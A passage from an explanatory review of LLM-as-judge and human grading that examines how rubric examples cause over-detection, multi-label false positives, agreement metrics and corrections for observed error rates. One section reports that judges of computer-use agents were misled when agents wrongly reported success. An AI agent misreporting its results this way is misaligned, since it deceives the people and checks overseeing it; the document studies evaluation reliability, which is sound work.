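Discarding the mildest errors brought GPT-4o's count close to the experts' 1.59 errors per passage, but the correlation hardly changed. Most of the extra errors had apparently done little to distort the scores. Over-detection may not matter much for ranking translations alone, but it matters more to an editor who has to read each flag.

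The revised prompt also led GPT-4o to identify omissions, which it had not done at all with the original prompt. The example of an omission may have directed it to a type of error it had been missing. But the revision also added the explanations, the other example and the severity scale, so the study can't show that the example was responsible.

### Judges that miss failures

In other tasks, LLM judges mainly err by accepting failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on a computer or phone. Each judge read the agent's actions and reasoning, looked at the last few screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. When the judges' results were pooled, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one. Failed runs made up 57% of the set, which explains only part of this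 imbalance.

The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. On 284 especially difficult runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, no better than calling every run a failure. The average judge was right 52% of the time. One small open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, caught 1.5% of the failed runs in the difficult set.

The judges seem to have relied on the agents' own accounts. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written actions and reasoning, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with 5–7% when they changed the screenshots. An agent that wrongly reported success could therefore mislead a judge that had evidence of the failure. A news summary doesn't include a claim that it succeeded, so this cause of leniency may be weaker in the editor's case.

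GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, marked about twice as many translation errors as the experts did but accepted 31% of the failed computer runs. A judge's strictness therefore depends on the task and the prompt as well as on the model. Peng and colleagues also report that GPT-5.4 was strict with the programming records but more permissive with research reports, where it often accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive with the programming records but strict about facts and formatting in the reports.

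Softening a rubric can therefore help one judge and harm another. Peng and colleagues gave six judges a flexible prompt, which accepted equivalent wording, and a strict one, which required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria. On the programming records, the flexible prompt made five of the six judges less accurate. The strict prompt improved Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but made Kimi K2.6 worse by 9.2. An example failure that makes a judge stricter could help if the judge misses many errors.

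### People and LLM judges with the same examples

We don't know whether an example failure causes more over-detection in people or in LLM judges, because none of these studies varies only the example failures in a rubric and gives each version to both. Wang and colleagues compare the errors that people and models marked, but the models worked from a simplified list of error types. The experiments on rarity tested people or a small neural network, and the MagicSchool study had no human graders using the same rubrics.

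Human and LLM graders could also differ in when their false flags appear. A person may gradually forget the bridge example, and their idea of an unsupported claim may change as they read more summaries. If the example causes an LLM judge's false flags and the judge grades each summary separately, the flags should be about as common at the end of a randomly ordered batch as at the beginning.

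## What happens when a grader may attach several labels to one response?

A false-positive rate describes one label, but most rubrics for classifying errors have several. Graders can often attach as many as seem to fit, and each label gives them another chance to be wrong about the same response. The mistakes are also harder to count, because a second label can be right, redundant or false.

### Three reasons for a second label

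The editor's rubric has the labels "unsupported claim", "omission" and "wrong attribution". In the library article, the council votes to close the library, and the £2 million estimate comes from Tom Okafor, not Dana Reyes. Suppose the vote is the only main point, and a grader gives two labels to each of these summaries:

| Summary | Labels | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick council discussed the library after a fall in visitor numbers. | Unsupported claim, omission | Two: an invented fall in visitor numbers and a missing vote |
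| Harwick council voted to close the library. Dana Reyes said repairs would cost £2 million. | Wrong attribution, unsupported claim | One, which fits both definitions |
| Harwick council voted to close the library after a fall in visitor numbers. | Unsupported claim, wrong attribution | One, and the second label is false |

Correcting the summaries shows the difference. The first needs two corrections. In the second, replacing Reyes with Okafor removes the reason for both labels. In the third, deleting the invented cause fixes the summary. The "wrong attribution" label never applied to it, because the summary doesn't credit anyone with someone else's words or actions.

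The second summary shows a problem with the rubric, and the third shows a problem with the grader. Comparing the grader's labels with reference labels can fail to distinguish these problems. If the expert recorded only "wrong attribution" for the second summary, the grader's "unsupported claim" label counts as a false positive, even though the grader applied the definition correctly.

An example failure could make either problem worse. The bridge example uses a wrong detail to illustrate "unsupported claim", and a wrong name is also a wrong detail, so a grader who has seen the example may add that label to every wrong attribution.

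The definitions of error types can overlap, as they do in *COCOABENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks that combine images, web search and programming. The developers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 identify the causes of 712 failed runs, and they illustrate their error types with example failures. In one, an agent had to find the month with the highest profit margin and the year with the most volatile margins. It worked out both but submitted only the month. The developers classify this as a "format error", which includes incomplete answers. But "incorrect reasoning" includes solving a simpler problem than the one set, and a grader could see answering half the question that way. The example helps because the developers explain that the agent's analysis was sound.

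In a less clear-cut example, an agent had to count citations in the main body of a thesis but also counted one in an appendix. The developers call this "imprecision". But their definition of "incorrect reasoning" mentions abandoning core constraints, and the limit to the main body was arguably one. Graders can learn from the example that "imprecision" applies, but not whether "incorrect reasoning" does too.

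When labels overlap, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies a behaviour by its effect. The paper studies debates in which several LLM agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Drift in the agents' answers can be a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, or a recovery failure if it leads the group away from a correction it already had. The grader has to decide which effect the drift had, and sometimes the drift has both effects.

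Labels also overlap more often when an error only has to match part of a definition. The Reyes summary would almost always receive two labels if the editor told graders to include every label that matched even partly, but it would receive one if they had to choose the best match.

### How false labels add up

Suppose a response has no errors and the rubric has k labels. If the grader wrongly assigns each label with probability f, it avoids a given false label with probability 1 − f. If the mistakes are independent, it avoids all of them with probability (1 − f)^k, so:

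chance of at least one false label = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With 14 labels and a false-positive rate of 5% for each, a grader would attach at least one false label to about half of all sound responses (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51).

| False-positive rate per label | 3 labels | 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 13% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 10% | 27% | 77% |

If a response has errors, k counts only the labels that don't apply. In a 14-label rubric, a response with two real errors still has 12 chances of a false label, and the probability of at least one is 46%.

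By the same arithmetic, the effects of example failures could add up. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that an example raises a label's false-positive rate from 2% to 8%. Adding an example for one of the editor's three labels raises the share of sound summaries with a false label from 6% to 12%. Adding examples for all three raises it to 22%. In a 14-label rubric, adding an example for every label would raise the share from 25% to 69%. These figures assume that each example affects only its own label, which may be wrong, since an example could also draw attention away from other errors.

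A grader's mistakes are rarely independent. A strict grader may add several false labels to one clumsy response and none to the next, so false labels fall on fewer responses than if the mistakes were independent. If all 14 labels always went wrong together, only 5% of sound responses would have any false labels, and each of these would have all 14. If the grader never added more than one false label to a response, 70% of sound responses (14 × 5%) would have one. The average is 0.7 false labels per sound response in every case, so it doesn't show how many responses are affected.

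MagicSchool's 21 judges allow a rough check of the formula, because nearly all their flags were false. Their flag rates varied widely, so the calculation multiplies each judge's value of 1 − f. If the judges had erred independently, about 87% of the responses would have received at least one flag. The actual share was 84%.

Those judges worked separately, but when a single judge lists all its labels in one answer, the earlier labels can influence the later ones. After writing "wrong attribution", the judge might be more likely to add a related label such as "unsupported claim". It might also stop after two labels because the lists in its examples have two. Either would make its mistakes depend on each other.

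The way a rubric asks for labels could affect human graders too. A grader who must answer yes or no for every label has to consider each one, and will probably overlook fewer errors than a grader who picks labels from a list. But each question is also another chance to say yes by mistake. No study in this section compares these formats or varies only the example failures.

### MAST and its reuse

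The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is a widely reused list of 14 failure types for multi-agent LLM systems. It groups them into three categories: specification and system design, coordination between agents, and verification. Its developers studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators. They refined the list over repeated rounds of annotation and reached high agreement, with a kappa of 0.88. But annotators who learn the definitions this way may agree more than people who are new to them.

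The developers also built an LLM judge for the list. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* to test whether training three small models to share information had improved their teamwork. They kept the judge's prompt unchanged, including the definitions and examples for all 14 types, and replaced only the underlying model, with GPT-5-mini. The table shows the share of conversations that received each label or category, with selected labels from the first category.

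| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification and system design** | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Repeated steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Unaware of when to stop | 18.5% | 22.4% |
| Loss of conversation history | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Coordination between agents** | 67.8% | 62.0% |
| **Verification and termination** | 58.8% | 53.5% |
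| Average number of failure types | 3.29 | 3.20 |

A rate of 88% looks like over-detection, and a category is especially prone to this because a single label puts a conversation in it. With five labels, each with a false-positive rate of 5%, 23% of sound conversations would fall into the category by mistake. But here nearly all of the rate comes from one label, "repeated steps". Before training, only about 3% of conversations were in the category without that label.

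Much of the repetition was probably real. In two of the three tasks, four agents spoke in a fixed order for five rounds, so they produced 20 messages even if they had settled the question after eight. Agents with nothing new to add would tend to restate their positions. In a conversation from another task, which was not part of the MAST analysis, an agent reported the same wrong count in the first and third rounds. Chen and colleagues also treat repetition as a failure that their training did not remove.

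Such repetition may not always be a failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinating program. It argues that "repeated steps" presupposes a shared process and does not arise when each agent has its own context. The agents in Chen and colleagues' tasks fell between these cases, since they shared a conversation but had private information in two of the tasks. Repetition may be wasteful when an agent redoes finished work, but useful when it restates a fact that a teammate has overlooked. A judge given definitions and examples from systems with a shared workspace may not distinguish between the two.

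The judge also never assigned "disobeying the role specification", and it assigned "conversation reset" to at most 0.1% of conversations, although its prompt defined both and gave examples. So including an example of an error in the prompt isn't enough to make a judge over-report it. The examples may still have encouraged this judge to report repetition, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this by running the judge without them. Reference labels for a sample of the conversations would show how often the "repeated steps" label was correct.

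Over-detection could matter even in a comparison where the judge treats both models alike. The share of conversations that receive a label is:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, then:

change in observed rate = change in true rate × (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose training reduced needless repetition from 40% of conversations to 30%, and the judge had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 75%. The observed rate would fall only from 83% to 81%, because false labels would hide most of the improvement. The nearly unchanged rate of "repeated steps" could therefore mean that nothing changed or that the judge could hardly detect the change.

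*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to agents carrying out investigations, also reports labels for successful runs. "Incorrect verification", which means that an agent wrongly approved a faulty result, was the label that best separated failed runs from successful ones:

| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
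| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the label appeared on 94% of failed runs but also on half the successful ones. Some of the labels on successful runs may be correct, since an agent can approve a faulty result and still succeed later. But a user who saw only the figure for failed runs might conclude that bad checking explained nearly all the failures.

Even the category names can change meaning as others adopt them. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, uses MAST's three categories but includes hallucinations by a single LLM under "inter-agent misalignment". The corresponding labels in Chen and colleagues' list cover problems such as withholding information and ignoring a teammate. A grader who followed the broader description would assign the category more often, so rates from the two versions would not be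 comparable.

### Labels on debates that succeeded

Pitre and colleagues developed their own list of errors from 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5.4-nano summarised what had gone wrong in each debate and then wrote three to eight tags, with evidence for each. Later steps merged similar tags and sorted them into six broad categories, such as reasoning, consensus and recovery.

Requiring at least three tags could produce extra labels, because a grader who finds one clear fault in a debate must still add two more tags. Some of these might restate the same fault and fall under the same label, but others could fall under a second one.

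The researchers also had the model label 500 debates that had ended in a correct answer. This time the prompt didn't reveal the outcome and gave the model the option of listing no errors. The model still listed at least one error in 91.2% of the debates, with an average of 2.4.

These labels may be correct, since agents can reason badly in the first round and correct themselves in the third. But nearly all successful debates have at least one error label, so the presence of one is little help in judging whether a debate went well. Having many labels to choose from also makes such a figure easy to reach. The list has 24 at its second level, and if each appeared independently on 10% of debates, the average would be 2.4 labels per debate and about 92% of debates would have at least one. These figures would be the same whether the labels were correct or assigned at random, so we can't use the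 total to tell which they are.

Individual labels were more informative:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools and evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed debates differ from successful ones mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes. The difference in persistent wrong framing is too large to dismiss, but the two groups were labelled with different prompts, and the prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure. Communication errors were more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%). The researchers attribute this mostly to minor problems that only the prompt for successful debates picked up, so they interpret only large gaps. If they are right, the wording of a prompt can nearly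 double how often a label appears.

Two labels can often occur together just because both are common, even if they name different faults. Pitre and colleagues found both recovery and consensus errors in 78.6% of failed debates, and take such overlaps as a sign that recovery is entangled with other parts of the discussion. However, recovery errors appeared in 94.9% of the debates and consensus errors in 83.4%. Two unrelated labels with those rates would coincide in 79.1% of cases (0.949 × 0.834), and the smallest possible overlap is 78.3%, so the high figure mostly reflects how common both labels are. Testing whether two labels duplicate each other requires comparing their overlap with the overlap expected by chance, and that comparison works poorly when a grader assigns both to almost everything.

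LLM labels can also vary between runs. In a related experiment, a newer model checked 304 debates twice for "premature consensus", in which agents agree too early, using nearly identical definitions. The two runs agreed on 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62). In the rest, the label depended on the run or on small differences in the definitions' wording. This variation may matter little in an average over many debates, but it matters to someone who wants to know what went wrong in a particular one.

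### Measuring agreement on sets of labels

When graders can assign several labels, they can agree in part. The Jaccard index measures how much two sets of labels overlap:

Jaccard index = labels in both sets / labels in either set

If the expert assigns "wrong attribution" and the grader assigns both "wrong attribution" and "unsupported claim", the index is 1/2. The distance is 1 minus the index. If neither assigns any label, they agree completely, so the index is usually set to 1.

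Suppose an expert and a grader label five summaries, with U for unsupported claim, O for omission and W for wrong attribution.

| Summary | Expert | Grader | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U, W | 0.5 |
| 2 | W | U, W | 0.5 |
| 3 | O, U | O, U | 1 |
| 4 | None | U | 0 |
| 5 | None | None | 1 |

The expert and the grader assign exactly the same labels to two of the five summaries, or 40%. The average Jaccard index is 0.60 because it also counts the partial overlap on the first two summaries. The index doesn't show who assigned the extra labels, since it would also be 0.60 if the expert had. The average number of labels per summary shows that the grader assigned more, 1.4 compared with the expert's 0.8.

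Calculating kappa separately for each label shows which labels the graders disagree on. Kappa is 1 for "omission", 0.55 for "wrong attribution" and 0.29 for "unsupported claim". If the rubric's only example failure illustrates an unsupported claim, the low kappa is a reason to examine the example, though it doesn't show that the example caused the disagreement. A real test would need far more than five summaries.

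Like simple percentage agreement, the average Jaccard index needs a correction for chance. One way to estimate this is to compare each of the expert's sets with every one of the grader's sets. The average index for these 25 pairs is 0.31. The correction then has the same form as kappa:

(0.60 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.42

To check their labels, Pitre and colleagues had three people annotate each of 200 failed debates. The annotators first described the errors in their own words, then assigned every label that applied from the list. Their label sets had a Jaccard agreement of 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed labels. Annotators who disagree about which kind of consensus failure occurred still agree on the broad category if both kinds belong to it.

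The researchers compared the automatic labels with the annotators' settled labels using micro-F1, which pools the labels from all responses before calculating F1. In the example above, the grader assigned 7 labels, including all 4 that the expert assigned, so micro-F1 is 2 × 4 / (7 + 4) ≈ 0.73. The automatic labels reached 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones.

Those are strong results, but high scores are easier to achieve when some labels are common. A rule could assign recovery, consensus and coordination errors to every failed debate without reading any of them. If the correct labels were about as common as the automatic ones on the six datasets without programming tasks, this rule would reach a micro-F1 of about 0.76. The automatic labels scored 0.91, only about 0.15 higher. The check also covered only failed debates, so it doesn't show how many of the errors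 labeled in successful debates were real.

### Allowing only one label

If graders may assign only one label per response, they can't attach several labels to one fault. Each response can also get at most one false label, and the error shares add up to no more than 100%, which makes a report easier to read. For the Reyes summary, the grader would have to choose between "wrong attribution" and "unsupported claim", and the rubric could give priority to the more specific label.

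Limiting graders to one label hides real errors. In the first summary in this section, a grader would have to ignore either the invented fall in visitor numbers or the missing vote, and an editor who fixed only the labelled error would publish the other. More would be missed in the debates. Failed debates had errors in about 3.3 of the six broad categories on average, again excluding programming tasks. Even if some of those labels were false, a single label would probably omit many of the errors.

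When graders can attach only one label, over-detecting one error can also make them miss another. If the bridge example makes "unsupported claim" come to mind first, a grader who can attach several labels may add it to a correct "wrong attribution", while a grader limited to one may assign it instead. The wrong attribution then goes unrecorded, and the editor will overestimate unsupported claims and underestimate wrong attributions.

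Allowing one label per fault avoids some of this. The first summary keeps both its labels, while the Reyes summary gets one. The grader has to identify each fault separately, for instance by quoting the words that are wrong. Quoting would also make the false "wrong attribution" label on the third summary easier to catch, since no name in that summary is wrong. Omissions are harder because the summary has no words to quote, so the grader would have to quote the article instead.

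Faults are easier to separate in a short summary than in a long conversation. In Pitre and colleagues' data, when agents ignored a correction, premature consensus began later in the same debate 60.4% of the time. One grader might count two faults, because the agents could have taken up the correction or kept debating instead of agreeing too early, while another might count one fault that lasted several rounds. Unless the rubric defines where one fault ends and the next begins, the two graders will report different numbers of errors even if they agree about what happened.

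## How can one test whether a rubric's examples distort the grades?

The most direct test is to have graders label the same responses using versions of a rubric that differ only in their examples. None of the studies described so far does this for example failures with both people and LLM judges. The editor could run this test with the rubric for news summaries.

### Four versions of the rubric

| Version | Contents |
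|---|---|
| Definitions only | The three labels and their definitions |
| Example failure | The definitions, and the bridge summary with the wrong date under "unsupported claim" |
| Failure and passing example | The same, plus a sound bridge summary that says "in May" where the article says "4 May" |
| Moved example | The definitions, and a bridge summary that leaves out the opening, under "omission" |

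The moved example tests whether graders become stricter simply because the rubric is longer. If so, they would assign "unsupported claim" more often in this version too. If the example itself is responsible, the extra labels should move to "omission". The editor shouldn't simply put the wrong date under "omission", because the example would then contradict the definition, as in Mishra and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels.

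The test set needs some summaries that resemble the example and some that don't. The faulty summaries should include wrong dates and other unsupported claims, such as invented causes. Some of the sound ones should give dates less precisely than the article does. The editor should leave out the example texts and all other summaries of the bridge article, since a judge could copy its answer from the example.

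Experts should write the reference labels from scratch, using only the definitions, so that neither the bridge example nor a judge's labels can bias them.

About 200 faulty and 200 sound summaries would give each comparison an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 80% to 90%, or in the false-positive rate from 2% to 8%. This assumes that the verdicts are independent, which verdicts from the same person are not, so recruiting more raters is better than giving each rater more summaries. If only 5% of summaries are faulty, the experts would have to read 4,000 to find 200, so the editor may prefer to plant errors in sound summaries.

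Each human rater should receive one version at random, because a rater who has read the bridge example can't forget it before grading with another version. An LLM judge can grade every summary with every version, as long as each grade comes from a separate call. The editor should keep the model and its settings fixed and repeat each call to see how much the verdicts vary when the rubric and summary stay the same. Repeating the experiment with other examples would also help, since the choice of a single example moved the acceptance rate by 18 points in Ahmad and colleagues' study.

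### What each pattern would show

| Change from the version with definitions only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More labels, with higher recall and higher precision | The example clarified the label |
| More labels, with lower precision | Over-detection |
| Extra false flags mostly on summaries that resemble the example | Anchoring on the example |
| More wrong dates found, but fewer invented causes | The example narrowed the label |
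| A similar rise in "unsupported claim" with the moved example | Something other than the example's content, such as a longer rubric |

Several of these can happen at once, and overall figures may hide them. Here are some invented results, showing how many summaries in each group of 100 receive the label "unsupported claim":

| Summaries | Definitions only | Example failure | Failure and passing example | Moved example |
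|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 80 | 92 | 91 | 80 |
| Invented cause | 80 | 70 | 76 | 79 |
| Sound, with a less precise date | 4 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Other sound summaries | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

When the rubric includes the example failure, recall hardly changes, rising from 80% to 81%, because the graders find 12 more wrong dates but miss 10 more invented causes. The false-positive rate rises from 3% to 11.5%, and 16 of the 17 extra false flags are on summaries with less precise dates. The graders have both narrowed the label and anchored on the example.

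Precision falls only from 96% to 88% because half the summaries in this test set are faulty. If only 5% were faulty, with the same mix of summaries within the faulty and sound groups, precision would fall from 58% to 27%. The editor should therefore recalculate precision for the share of faulty summaries expected in practice.

Recall and the false-positive rate can also rise together just because graders have become readier to flag. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this readiness from the ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones. It measures the ability with d′:

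d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A grader with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% has a d′ of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. If recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 8%, d′ is about 2.7, so the grader finds more errors but is no better at distinguishing them from non-errors. If the example had clarified the label, d′ should have gone up.

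### Why agreement can't settle it

A shared example can make graders agree on a wrong label, so higher agreement among graders when the rubric includes the example doesn't show that their grades are more accurate. Comparing the grades with reference labels takes more work but can reveal these errors.

Suppose two graders read 100 summaries, of which ten contain an unsupported claim. When the rubric contains only definitions, each grader finds eight of the ten, but they miss different ones. They agree on 96 summaries, and their kappa is 0.73. When the rubric includes the bridge example, both graders flag the same eight faulty summaries and the same ten sound summaries with imprecise dates. Their kappa rises to 1, but only 44% of their flags are correct.

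*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) guards against this by adding answers whose scores are known in advance. LLM judges graded exam answers written by six model configurations, along with an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. The empty sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The editor could similarly include summaries made of sentences copied from the article, which can omit things but should contain no unsupported claims.

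### Removing parts of a rubric

Lin also removed parts of the rubric and had the judges grade the same answers again. This is close to the four-version experiment, but the removed parts were not example failures. The test used 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams and six judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each at three levels of reasoning effort. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. A value of 1 means it doesn't matter which judge grades an answer.

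| What the judges received | Intraclass correlation | Change in average score (share of full marks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer, without the criteria and score levels | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference while the judges still had the official answer. Without that answer, they graded more generously and less reliably. This effect was greatest on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer. On a mathematics question that the judge could solve itself, the scores still separated the answers as well as before.

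The editor's judge can check facts against the article, so it may also depend less on the rubric for them. But it still needs the definition or an example to decide whether writing "March" for "12 March" deserves a label.

The study used only 12 questions, the judges graded each answer only once in each condition, and no human markers took part. Three questions had no official answer to keep, so removing their criteria left the judge with only the question and the answer being graded. The study shows that regrading the same answers can reveal which part of a rubric matters, but it does not show what effect an example failure has.

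It also gives a reason to be careful with reliability figures. On six other questions without published criteria, the intraclass correlation was only 0.466, although the judges' scores for each answer were about as close together as on questions with detailed rubrics. The correlation was low because the answers all received similar scores. An example failure that changes the spread of scores across answers could therefore change reliability even if the judges disagree by the same amount.

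### Predicting verdicts without the response

Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers on rubric text alone, and these predicted an LLM judge's verdicts on medical answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. Always guessing the most common verdict would score 0.50 on this measure, although it would be right 78–89% of the time on the main dataset.

The words "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge found unmet, but those criteria may have been harder to meet. The researchers therefore also tested whether the judge reacted to the response. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, again the small Qwen2.5-7B, favored the answer meant to meet the criterion in 37.7% of the pairs, favored the other in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand,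 but some answers may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

The editor couldn't use the classifier test directly, because a rubric with three labels contains too little text to train a classifier. The paired answers are easier to adapt. The editor could take a sound summary, add an invented cause to a copy, and have the judge grade both using each version of the rubric. If the judge flags the sound summary only when the rubric contains the bridge example, the example is the likely reason. Neither of Bagaria and colleagues' tests varied examples this way.

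### Checking for other faults first

A poor definition can cause some of the same mistakes as a misleading example, so it helps to check the rest of the rubric before the experiment. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists faults to check for. To develop the list, three experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. GPT-5.2 proposed categories from the experts' first comments, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds.

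| Fault | Meaning | Kappa | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses vague terms such as "clear" without explaining them | 0.59 | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | 0.54 | 86.7% |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a factual check without the means to do it | 0.73 | 86.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 0.57 | 80.0% |
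| Missing criteria | Leaves out something the task requires | 0.69 | 86.7% |
| Hackable | Gives top scores for superficial features | 0.74 | 93.3% |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad responses similar scores | 0.86 | 93.3% |
| Redundant criteria | Counts the same thing more than once | 0.70 | 86.7% |

Overall, pairs of experts agreed 87.4% of the time. Qi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.64, though the eight values in their table average 0.68. The percentages are consistent with a final check of as few as ten rubrics, in which case a single rubric would account for the gap between 86.7% and 93.3%. The differences between the faults may therefore be due to chance.

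None of the eight faults covers an example that distorts the grades. Examples can even remedy one of the faults, since a criterion with a vague term doesn't count as subjective if examples explain the term. The editor's rubric could pass this check and still lead graders to flag every imprecise date. But the check could reveal that "unsupported claim" and "wrong attribution" overlap, which would produce double labels with or without an example.

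Rubrics with more faults did somewhat worse. When a judge disagreed with human preferences, its rubric had 3.66 faults on average, compared with 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation was weak (0.162), so the number of faults is a poor predictor of how well a particular rubric will work.

A later version of *RIFT* tests its methods by planting known faults in sound rubrics. A simple classifier, given 17 measurements of a rubric, correctly identified the planted fault from eight possibilities 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. An editor could plant an example failure the same way, but that experiment measured changes in the rubrics, not in the grades responses received.

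### Separating the example's effect from the grader's

The results of the four-version experiment would reflect several influences. Some raters are stricter than others, some summaries are harder, and the example may affect LLM judges more than people. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute that can estimate such influences together. It uses generalised linear models, which predict a grade from a weighted sum of factors.

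The framework has terms for the grader, the response and combinations of the two. It has none for a rubric's examples, but the editor could add one. For the label "unsupported claim" on sound summaries, the model could be:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + example + LLM judge + (example × LLM judge) + individual grader + summary

The odds are the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose the example raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 4% for people and from 2% to 8% for LLM judges. The log-odds then rise by 0.71 for people and 1.45 for LLM judges. The "example" term is 0.71, and the combined term is the difference between the two rises, 0.74. A combined term clearly above zero would mean that the example affects LLM judges more than people.

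The editor could add another term for summaries that resemble the example. If the example raises the log-odds of a flag mainly on those summaries, graders are probably anchoring on the example's content.

Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian version of these models, which gives a range of plausible values for each effect. They suggest that a researcher could treat an effect as negligible if its whole range lies between −0.18 and 0.18. A rise of 0.18 in the log-odds would increase a false-positive rate of 2% to about 2.4%, or four more false flags among 1,000 sound summaries.

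The models can also show whether graders disagree at random or differ consistently on particular responses. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary of the framework, the models work for pass-or-fail verdicts, scores on a scale, and counts such as the number of mistakes in a response. The editor could model the number of labels per summary to test whether an example increases it, and also measure how well the sets of labels match.

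All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how real judges behave. In one, a fictional researcher gives an LLM judge her rubric and a few graded responses, but the analysis doesn't test whether those responses influenced the judge's scores.

### Correcting an observed error rate

Once an experiment has measured a judge's recall and false-positive rate, the editor can use them to correct the error rates it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

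true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With the bridge example, the editor's grader flagged 121 of 1,000 summaries, or 12.1%. Its recall was 90% and its false-positive rate 8%:

(0.121 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.041 / 0.82 = 0.05

The corrected rate is 5%, which matches the 50 faulty summaries in the batch. When the rubric contained only definitions, the grader flagged 5.9% of the summaries, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the formula again gives 5%. The formula can therefore remove the example's effect from the overall rate, but it doesn't show which 45 of the 121 flags are correct, so the editor still has to read all 121 flagged summaries.

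The result is uncertain because the recall and false-positive rate are estimates. If they came from 100 faulty and 100 sound summaries, the 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues' formula runs from 0% to about 11%. With 1,000 sound summaries instead of 100, it narrows to roughly 2% to 8%. When an error is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so adding sound summaries narrows the interval more than adding faulty ones.

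Expert labels alone may give a better estimate. If experts labelled 200 randomly chosen summaries and found errors in 5%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses, and found that none would have given a more precise estimate than the human labels used to check it. The correction is more useful when the labels already exist and the judge has to grade many later batches.

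The true error rate may differ between those batches, but the judge's recall and false-positive rate must stay the same. Example failures make this less likely. If the bridge example leads a judge to flag imprecise dates, its false-positive rate will be higher in a batch with more such dates. Suppose it rises to 12% while the true error rate stays at 5%. The judge will flag 15.9% of the summaries, and a correction that still uses 8% will give an estimated error rate of 9.6%, almost twice the true rate. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring a judge separately on groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results. The editor could do this for summaries with and without imprecise dates.

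The correction also fails if the judge's recall is no higher than its false-positive rate, because the judge's flags then contain no useful information about the error. If the two rates are close, the correction is unstable. With a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%, misestimating the false-positive rate by one percentage point would change an estimate of 5% by nearly ten percentage points. Biased reference labels will also bias the corrected rate.

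### Correcting several categories at once

With more than two categories, the editor needs to know how often the judge confuses each one with every other. A table of these rates is called a confusion matrix. Suppose each summary has at most one error and the judge must choose one of three answers:

| Judge's answer | True unsupported claim | True wrong attribution | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 90% | 30% | 8% |
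| Wrong attribution | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| No error | 10% | 10% | 92% |

The judge reports unsupported claims in 14.3% of summaries and wrong attributions in 6%. Since it finds only 60% of wrong attributions and never uses that label by mistake, the true rate is 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%. If u is the true rate of unsupported claims, then:

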